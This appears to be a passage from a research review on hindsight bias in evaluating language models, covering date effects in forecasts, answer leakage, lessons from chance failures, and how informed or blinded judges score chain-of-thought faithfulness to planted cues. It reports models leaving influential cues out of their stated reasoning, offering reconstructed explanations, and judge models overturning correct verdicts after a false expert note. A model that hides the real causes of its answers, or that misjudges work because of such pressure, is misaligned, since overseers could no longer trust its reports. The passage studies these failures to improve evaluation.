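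Later knowledge can also affect an answer when nobody has mentioned the outcome, because a date may be enough. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave 15 models monthly snapshots of US economic data, containing only figures available at the time, and asked each for eight hypotheses about where the market was heading. Some prompts included the date and some left it out. Jia measured how much more often a model was pessimistic about 11 crisis months, most of them in the financial crisis of 2008–2009, than about 36 calm months:

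date effect = gap with the date − gap without the date

Suppose that when a model is given dates, it is pessimistic in 70% of its hypotheses about crisis months and 40% of those about calm months, a gap of 30 points. If the gap is 5 points without dates, the date effect is 25 points. All six models from 2026 showed a clear date effect, as did four of the five from 2025. Jia could measure the effect in three models from 2024, and none showed a clear one.

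Jia also attached false dates, 66 months away from the true ones. In the affected models, pessimism followed the false date. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between crisis and calm months was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted the answers by their false dates than by their true ones. A model that expects a crash because of the label "October 2008" could still cite the unemployment figures to justify its forecast, and a reader who didn't know about the label might find the explanation convincing.

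Not all of this is strictly hindsight. An economist in October 2008 would also have been gloomier than the monthly statistics alone suggested, because she knew that banks were failing. Jia therefore claims only that the models use knowledge of the period, which need not include what happened next. The measured effect can also change with numerical precision. When Jia ran one Qwen model at higher precision, its date effect fell from 19.3 points to 5.6, which is compatible with no effect.

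### When the wording gives the answer away

A copy of the model that hasn't been told the answer may still pick it up from the text it receives, because people who know an answer often reveal it without meaning to. Peter Hase, Sarah Wiegreffe and their colleagues drew attention to this problem in research on models that write explanations. If the writer already has the correct label, such as "outdoors" for a description of a photograph, the explanation tends to reveal it. A reader who sees "people surf in the sea" can guess the label without learning why a model chose it. Researchers who test explanations by how well they help readers predict a model's answer therefore have to check whether the explanations merely give that answer away. Mayne and colleagues reduced this problem by asking their predictors about a different case from the one explained.

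Deleting the answer from a text isn't enough, because the writer's knowledge also affects which details go in. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured this in medical tests for AI models. Developers often base such tests on discharge notes, which doctors write after making the diagnosis. The researchers gave four models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked them to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses:

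| Description of the patient | Correct diagnoses | Correct diagnoses after deleting diagnostic terms |
|---|---|---|
| Record from arrival, with earlier medical history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary in the style of a published test | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge notes | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses made every description less informative but left the differences between them almost unchanged. The remaining clues include words such as "melena", black stools that are a sign of bleeding in the gut. The patient may have mentioned the black stools on arrival, or the doctor may have thought them worth including only after finding the bleeding. Zhu and colleagues can't tell which, because their record from arrival lacks the doctor's first conversation with the patient, so they treat the differences as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

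The models in that experiment were reading other people's hindsight, but models' own judgements also change when they see later data. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study by Matsuura and colleagues (2026) that compared models' judgements of clinical timelines and found shifts consistent with hindsight bias.

Knowing the whole case also makes it easy to see which fact mattered. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) describes an experiment on 33 cases in which models gathered evidence one step at a time. Right after the first step, the researchers added either the fact ranked most useful in hindsight or a comparison fact. The models were right 48.5% of the time with the useful fact and 3.0% of the time with the comparison fact. A reader who knows which fact mattered may too readily conclude that a model which didn't ask for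 it had overlooked it, just as Fischhoff's students thought they would have noticed the British officers' caution.

One remedy is to withhold later information from a model instead of asking the model to disregard it. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replay hospital admissions in stages, showing the model only the evidence available by each stage and leaving out the doctors' assessments. If they aren't sure when a result became known, they release it on the latest plausible day, so any error delays the result rather than revealing it early. A model that knows the answer and writes a "blind" prompt for a copy of itself would need similar care, because it might keep only the details that the answer made seem important.

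### Lessons from a single failure

AI agents increasingly write notes about past runs and read them before the next one, so a mistaken account of what went wrong can affect later decisions. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this in 256 invented tasks with 11 models. Each task offered two tools, one with a recorded success rate of 80% to 93% and one with a rate of 50% to 70%. In one version of a scripted earlier run, an agent chose the better tool and the tool failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run, and a new session of the same model read the lesson, the tools' full record and the result of the last run before choosing a tool.

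With this lesson, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. With an irrelevant note, or a lesson written after the better tool had succeeded, they chose it 0.4% of the time. The agent made the same decision in both runs, so only the outcome gave the writer a reason to draw a different lesson.

A single failure should have made little difference. In a sample task, the better tool had worked 202 times out of 240 and the worse one 145. Another failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, while the other's stays at 60.4%.

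Models varied widely around the average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading its lesson from the failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One of Opus's lessons correctly called the failure "expected variance". Switching tools was not always a clear mistake. When the record had no information about whether failures were independent, a recent failure might mean that the tool was currently broken, and the effect was 18.1 percentage points. The effect was 4.2 points when the record included a statement that failures were independent.

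The request itself may be part of the problem. The models wrote their lessons using instructions from an existing system, ReasoningBank, which tell the writer after a failure to think about why the run failed. This suggests that something needed correcting, as does asking a person what he wrongly took for granted. When Nakayashiki added three sentences asking the writer to judge the decision by what the agent had known beforehand, the rate of choosing the worse tool fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% with a neutral instruction that was the same after success and failure and allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4.

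Good luck did much less harm. When the worse tool had happened to succeed, models chose it 0.4% of the time after reading the lesson and 0.3% after reading an irrelevant note. This may be because the record was still evidence against it.

### Explaining a guess after seeing the answers

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three students' handwritten exam answers to the writers' ages and genders. The students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The youngest had written the most formal and hesitant answer, and the oldest had written mostly about ice hockey tickets. Each model stated its confidence and gave a brief reason for each match. In most sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked what had led the model to its choices.

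| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Later explanations that mentioned stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Random matching would be right a third of the time. The accuracy and confidence figures come only from sessions that gave no background about the texts, while the explanations also come from sessions that gave some.

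DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes far more often than any other model, although it was the least accurate and the most confident. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis doesn't track the quality of its judgement. This is a fair warning against trusting a model because it apologises thoughtfully, but it doesn't show that the apology was wrong. If DeepSeek did match the texts by stereotype, it judged the writers poorly but correctly explained why. GPT-4o made nearly as many mistakes and hardly ever mentioned stereotypes, while DeepSeek began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. Mentions of stereotypes may therefore reflect how a model usually responds to correction more than how it guessed.

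The study used only three texts in one language on one topic, and the texts deliberately go against stereotypes, so it can't show how often models misjudge writers in general. Lee has no figures for how well people do at the same task. The counts come from a search for words beginning with "stereotyp", which can't distinguish a model's admission of stereotyping from other uses of the word.

Better counting wouldn't make these explanations records of the first judgement. When the model writes its explanation, the conversation contains the three texts, its guesses and the correct ages. Anyone who saw that the model had attributed a teenager's formal answer to an adult could suggest stereotyping as the reason. The explanation could instead draw on the activations behind the original guesses, but Lee's experiment can't distinguish such a report from a reconstruction.

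Researchers could measure how much the reveal affects a model's account of its guesses by keeping the guesses fixed and changing the ages they announce, much as Fischhoff gave his students different endings. Jhang uses a similar design for forecasts. A model is told one of two possible outcomes of a short story and asked what it would have predicted from the situation alone. Jhang compares this answer with the probability the model gives in a session that asks about the same outcome without revealing that it happened. In Lee's task, the model has already made its guesses when the ages are announced, so if its account of them changed with the ages, the announcement would have to be the cause. Even then, the model might only be emphasising a different part of the same process.

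Asking the model before the reveal is simpler. A researcher can copy the conversation up to that point and ask for a full explanation there, even if the original conversation has gone further. Lee's models gave their brief reasons at that stage, and according to Lee they cited things such as emotional maturity when they attributed the teenager's answer to an adult. Those reasons may not be faithful either, but the correct ages can't have influenced them.

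## How do evaluators who know the answer bias the verdict on an explanation?

Asking a model for its reasons before it sees the right answer keeps hindsight out of its explanation, but hindsight can still affect the verdict because the researchers who score the explanation usually know the right answer. In a cue test, they also know which sentence they planted and that the model's answer changed. Many researchers have a second language model, called a judge, do the scoring and give it some of the same information.

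Knowing the answer could distort evaluators' verdicts in three ways. They may ask only about the cause they planted and overlook others. They may read a passing mention of that cause as an admission, or silence about it as concealment. They may also judge reasoning by whether it led to the right answer.

### Looking only for the planted cause

Hao and colleagues changed models' answers by inserting reasons into their chains of thought, then used a judge to classify the models' later explanations. The judge saw the planted reason, the model's list, the item missing from it and the model's explanation, and had to label the explanation as disclosure, fabricated or evasive. None of these labels seems to suit an explanation that is true but incomplete. If a model left Einstein off its list partly for the planted reason and partly to cover more fields, but mentioned only the fields, the judge would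 probably have to call its explanation fabricated.

That did little harm in this experiment, because the models almost always included the expected item when nobody inserted a reason to leave it out. It matters more when a cue changes the answer only in combination with another cause. Suppose a model misreads a chemistry question in a way that makes C attractive, and a professor's opinion then leads it to choose C. An explanation that cites the misreading fails the test even though it names a real cause, while one that credits the professor and adds invented chemistry passes.

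*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated system that tests many candidate influences on a model's decisions. For each influence, the system makes two edited versions of each input, one that strengthens the influence and one that weakens it. It looks for influences that shift the model's decisions but aren't cited in its reasoning. This can uncover causes that no researcher thought of planting, provided they are among the candidates.

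Nobody seems to have counted how many explanations fail a cue test while naming some other real cause, so the size of this error is unknown, though it could be large for some models. Zaman and Srivastava found that many chains of thought that left out the cue contained a step the answer depended on.

### When is a mention an admission?

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young scored the same 10,276 influenced answers in three ways. An automatic search for 38 patterns of wording, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the chains of thought. Three language models then voted on the chains of thought in which the search had found nothing. This step could only raise the rate, which rose to 82.6%. In the third method, Claude Sonnet 4 read every chain of thought and decided whether the cue had served as a reason for the answer. By that standard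 the rate was 69.7%.

The methods disagreed most about flattery cues, in which a Stanford professor endorsed the wrong answer:

| | Sonnet found an acknowledgement | Sonnet found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and vote found an acknowledgement | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
| Search and vote found none | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

The search and vote therefore gave a rate of 1,978 / 2,034, or 97.2%, and Sonnet gave 1,097 / 2,034, or 53.9%. The two methods agreed in 1,149 cases, or 56.5%. Some agreement would occur even if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

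agreement expected by chance = 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.537

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The value was low because Sonnet applied a stricter standard, not because the verdicts were haphazard. The search and vote also found all but two of the 1,097 acknowledgements that Sonnet found.

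A model often notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and reports that it also arrived at B. The search counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor. Sonnet doesn't, because the text presents the chemistry as the reason. Young considers both readings defensible and had no human verdicts to compare them with. The choice of method also affects how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 models by search and vote but seventh by Sonnet's verdicts, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

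An evaluator who knows that the professor's opinion changed the answer will find it hard to read such a passage neutrally, and may see it as an honest mention or as a cover story. A reader who didn't know about the experiment would probably conclude that the model had checked the professor's answer and agreed with it.

Knowing the cue may also help an evaluator find acknowledgements that other readers would miss. In one pattern, data attached to the question listed D as correct, and the model wrote that D seemed most consistent with "the expected format". Sonnet took this as an implicit reference to the data. A reader who didn't know about the cue might not have seen any admission there.

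Young's comparison shows how much the scoring standard matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of knowing which cues were planted. Young wrote the search patterns to find those cues, and the judges had to look for them too. No scorer read the same chains of thought without knowing about the cues.

Denials are also hard to score. *Biases in the Blind Spot* counts an influence as mentioned even when the model dismisses it as "not a factor". Zaman and Srivastava told their judge to count only statements that the cue had influenced the answer, since a model may repeat a cue to reject it. Their judge was usually wrong when it flagged an acknowledgement, while a judge based on GPT-4o was right 80% of the time on the same texts. Silence is no easier to interpret, since a final response may leave out a cue just to be brief.

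Reading more carefully may not settle whether a mention mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in a chain of thought by having the model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it:

advantage = P(same final answer | text including the step) − P(same final answer | text before the step)

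In one geometry problem, two steps began with almost the same words about a possible mistake. One made no difference, while the other raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Judges that read the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but far less well than the precision of the measurements allowed. Training a judge for the task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. Researchers could measure the effect of the sentence about the professor in the same way, instead of asking a judge whether it sounds like a reason.

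### Judging the reasoning by the answer

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether graders overlook bad reasoning when the answer is right. They took maths problems with sound solutions and spoiled the reasoning without changing the answer. They removed a necessary fact from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or substituted a circular argument. Nine models and 195 people then graded solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. A grade counted as accurate if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got less:

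| | Solving the problem | Grading sound solutions | Grading solutions with bad reasoning and a wrong answer | Grading solutions with bad reasoning and the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |
| Models (lowest to highest) | 94.7% or more | 90.5% or more | 97.4% or more | 25.2% to 83.4% |

The models also worked on harder problems than the people, so the two rows aren't directly comparable. But a right answer clearly made the models worse at noticing bad reasoning. OpenAI's o1 gave full marks to about three quarters of these flawed solutions, and the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5, gave full marks to about a sixth. Some of the disagreement may be over what counts as a flaw. People were close to chance when the only fault was a missing step, which a reader can often fill in.

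Nobody had told the models the right answers. In many cases they solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and missed the flaw or excused it. Sun and colleagues also took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted, and replaced the activations at the answer with those for a wrong answer. This changed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts. A solution with a wrong answer should be rejected, so some of these changes were right however the model judged the reasoning. The more telling result is that the models also criticised flaws in the reasoning much more often.

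One of the examples may show an informed evaluator making the opposite mistake. A boy has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the question is how many trucks he has. The spoiled solution surrounds the answer, 20, with invented laws such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. A second model, which Sun and colleagues used to classify the graders' reasoning, objected that GPT-6 Astra had credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. But the solution does say, in words, that 20 and its double, the number of cars, add up to 60. An evaluator who knew that the researchers had written this solution to be circular could easily overlook that.

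In most cue tests, the planted answer is wrong. If evaluators judge reasoning by whether its answer is correct, they will tend to be too hard on explanations for the planted answer, but nobody seems to have measured this.

One precaution is to hide the answer from the judge. *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (2026) removes the final answer before a judge scores the reasoning, but it doesn't report how much difference this makes, and the judge still sees reference steps that may give the answer away. Hiding the answer also may not be enough if the judge already knows it. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges given a reference answer that conflicted with their own knowledge tended to go by their own knowledge.

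### Comparing informed and blinded evaluators

Researchers could measure the effect of knowing the truth by giving two groups of evaluators the same explanations and telling only one group about the planted cause. Medical researchers have made similar comparisons in clinical trials, where the people assessing whether each patient has improved may or may not know who received the treatment.

A review of such comparisons, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, found that knowing which treatment patients had received affected assessors' results when the outcome was a matter of judgement. For yes-or-no outcomes of this kind, the ratio of unblinded to blinded results was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found that a treatment multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80, unblinded assessors would find a figure of about 0.51 (0.80 × 0.64).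 When the reviewers combined subjective outcomes with objective ones, such as death, the ratio was 1.01, or practically no difference.

Trials with and without blinding may differ in other ways, so comparisons within a single trial are more convincing. *The impact of blinding on trial results* combines three studies of this type and concludes that unblinded assessors probably exaggerate the benefits of treatment.

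An evaluator who knows which prompts contained a cue is in much the same position as an assessor who knows which patients received a drug. Young's results show that deciding whether an explanation acknowledges a cue also takes judgement, so a similar bias would not be surprising.

Researchers who study model judges have mostly hidden information other than the correct answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions, with and without the names of the models that wrote them. Without the names, the judges favored their own answers by 1.24 places in the ranking. Showing the names reduced this preference by 0.09 places. The judges were evidently responding to the text, so hiding the names didn't make them impartial.

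*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that seeing earlier scores affected judges' verdicts. The researchers tried step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning in one combination of model and task, and neither reduced the effect. The closest comparison may be in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), where judges scored the same responses with and without one layer of guidance, but both versions of the judge knew the correct category of each clip the responses described.

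None of these studies varied only what the judge knew about a planted cause, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison for explanations, with either human or model judges. Young's data is public, so the comparison would be fairly easy to run. One group of judges would learn which cue had changed the answer, while the other would see the same prompts and chains of thought and list the reasons the model gave. The set would also need cases where a cue was present but had no effect, to show whether informed judges find admissions even there.

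### Does gathering evidence protect a judge?

Studying judges who hold a false belief about the right verdict partly substitutes for that experiment. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task, such as moving customer records into a database. These judges can query the database, inspect files and run code, so they don't have to trust the agent.

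Each judge assessed every case three times without a hint, then three more times with a note claiming that an expert had reached the opposite verdict. The note was therefore false whenever the judge had been right at first. It overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the kind of task, and affected all four judges on all five sets of tasks. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 customer records were in place and passed the agent. With the note, it confirmed the same thing but wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and failed the agent.

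So gathering evidence did not fully protect the judges from bias. Longer investigations were associated with more overturned verdicts for the two Claude judges (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23) and fewer for the two open-weight judges (−0.12 and −0.27). This doesn't establish that investigating longer made the Claude judges worse, because difficult cases may both take longer and leave more room for doubt. A judge that finds evidence against the expert may also keep searching for whatever the expert saw.

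In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In another, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

Some of the deference that Brown and colleagues found was reasonable, since an expert's opinion is normally evidence. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been wrong without the note, adding the note corrected it 30% of the time. A one-line instruction to distrust earlier reviews cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also cut these corrections to 12%. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each part of the task reduced harmful reversals only to 16%. A note that asserted a failure had a much larger effect than one that asked the judge to check for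 it.

To find out why verdicts changed, Brown and colleagues had three models, one of them also a judge, compare each reversal with the same judge's assessment without the note. They classified 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' harmful reversals as cases where the judge reached the right conclusion and then overruled it. The transcript about the customer records fits that description well. But the three models had the right verdict and were required to attribute each reversal to one of three mechanisms, so their diagnoses could have the same problems that this kind of research is meant to expose.

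### When evaluators know too little

Keeping the answer from evaluators is also risky, because they may approve almost any explanation that sounds right. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) collected language models' explanations of why a system of rules had denied someone's request. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify it. The explanation mentioned only the assets. It was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused again.

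Arunkumar counts an explanation as sound if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision, which a program can work out exactly from the rules. Three judges each read 2,800 explanations of denials, most of which had several independent reasons. They rated whether the stated reasons were correct and whether acting on them would work:

| Judge | Explanations rated correct | How well the correctness rating identified sound explanations | How well the rating of whether acting on them would work did so |
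|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Each score is the probability that a sound explanation is rated higher than an unsound one, so 0.5 is guessing. The judges weren't necessarily wrong to call an unsound explanation correct, because it may have given a true reason. But their correctness ratings were also barely better than guessing at showing whether an explanation had given a true reason. Two judges did very well when asked about consequences, but without the exact check, nobody would have known that Qwen's answers to that question were much less reliable.

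These explanations are about an outside set of rules, not the model's own processing. A similar question about a model's own answer would be whether it changes when we remove what the explanation cites.

A judge also needs to see the material that a text is supposed to fit. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant said that its sources didn't have enough information to work out the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the sources, it found a price range in one of them. On one collection of texts, where guessing would score 0.5, the best of three judges scored 0.587 without the sources, and the worst scored 0.775 with them.

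A reference answer helped judges when a question had a single right answer. But when they checked news summaries, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision they had gained from seeing the article. Many different summaries can be good, and the same is probably true of explanations. A judge that compares an explanation with the one developers expected may therefore reject a true account because it is different. Kumar and colleagues' theory mostly failed to predict the size of such effects, so the exact figures may not apply to other tasks.

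A judge that gives consistent verdicts may still miss changes that matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited texts in ways that should or shouldn't affect the verdict. Judges that scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant edits scored only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones.

### What to tell an evaluator, and when

Evaluators need to know what changed an answer in order to check an explanation of it, but they don't need to know this to work out what the explanation claims. It would therefore make sense to separate these jobs:

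| Information | While working out what the explanation claims | While checking the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the model could see when it answered | Provide | Provide |
| Which part the researchers planted | Withhold | Provide |
| Whether that part changed the answer | Withhold | Provide |
| The right answer | Withhold if possible | Provide only to check factual claims |
| Other evaluators' verdicts | Withhold | Withhold until the evaluator has recorded a verdict |

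Before anyone reads the explanations, the researchers should test several possible causes, record which ones changed the answer, and decide what will count as an acknowledgement. Young recommends using at least two scoring methods and reporting the range. A reader who doesn't know the results can then list which factors each explanation presents as reasons, mentions in passing or rejects. The reader should also see prompts in which the cue had no effect, so that seeing a cue such as a mention of a professor doesn't reveal that it changed the answer.

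This reader may miss an indirect reference to the cue, such as "the expected format". An ordinary user would probably miss it too, so we can fairly conclude that the explanation didn't tell users about the cue.

Someone with the experimental results can then check the reader's list. If removing the professor's opinion changes the answer, a claim that the opinion played no part is false. If the explanation cites a chemical property instead, the researchers need to change that property and run the model again before they can call the explanation fabricated.

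The right answer will be the hardest thing to hide from judges, since a capable judge can often work it out. Researchers could avoid this problem by using choices that have no right answer, so that a judge can't approve of an explanation just because the choice was correct. For example, Plunkett and colleagues had models choose between flats on behalf of Macbeth.
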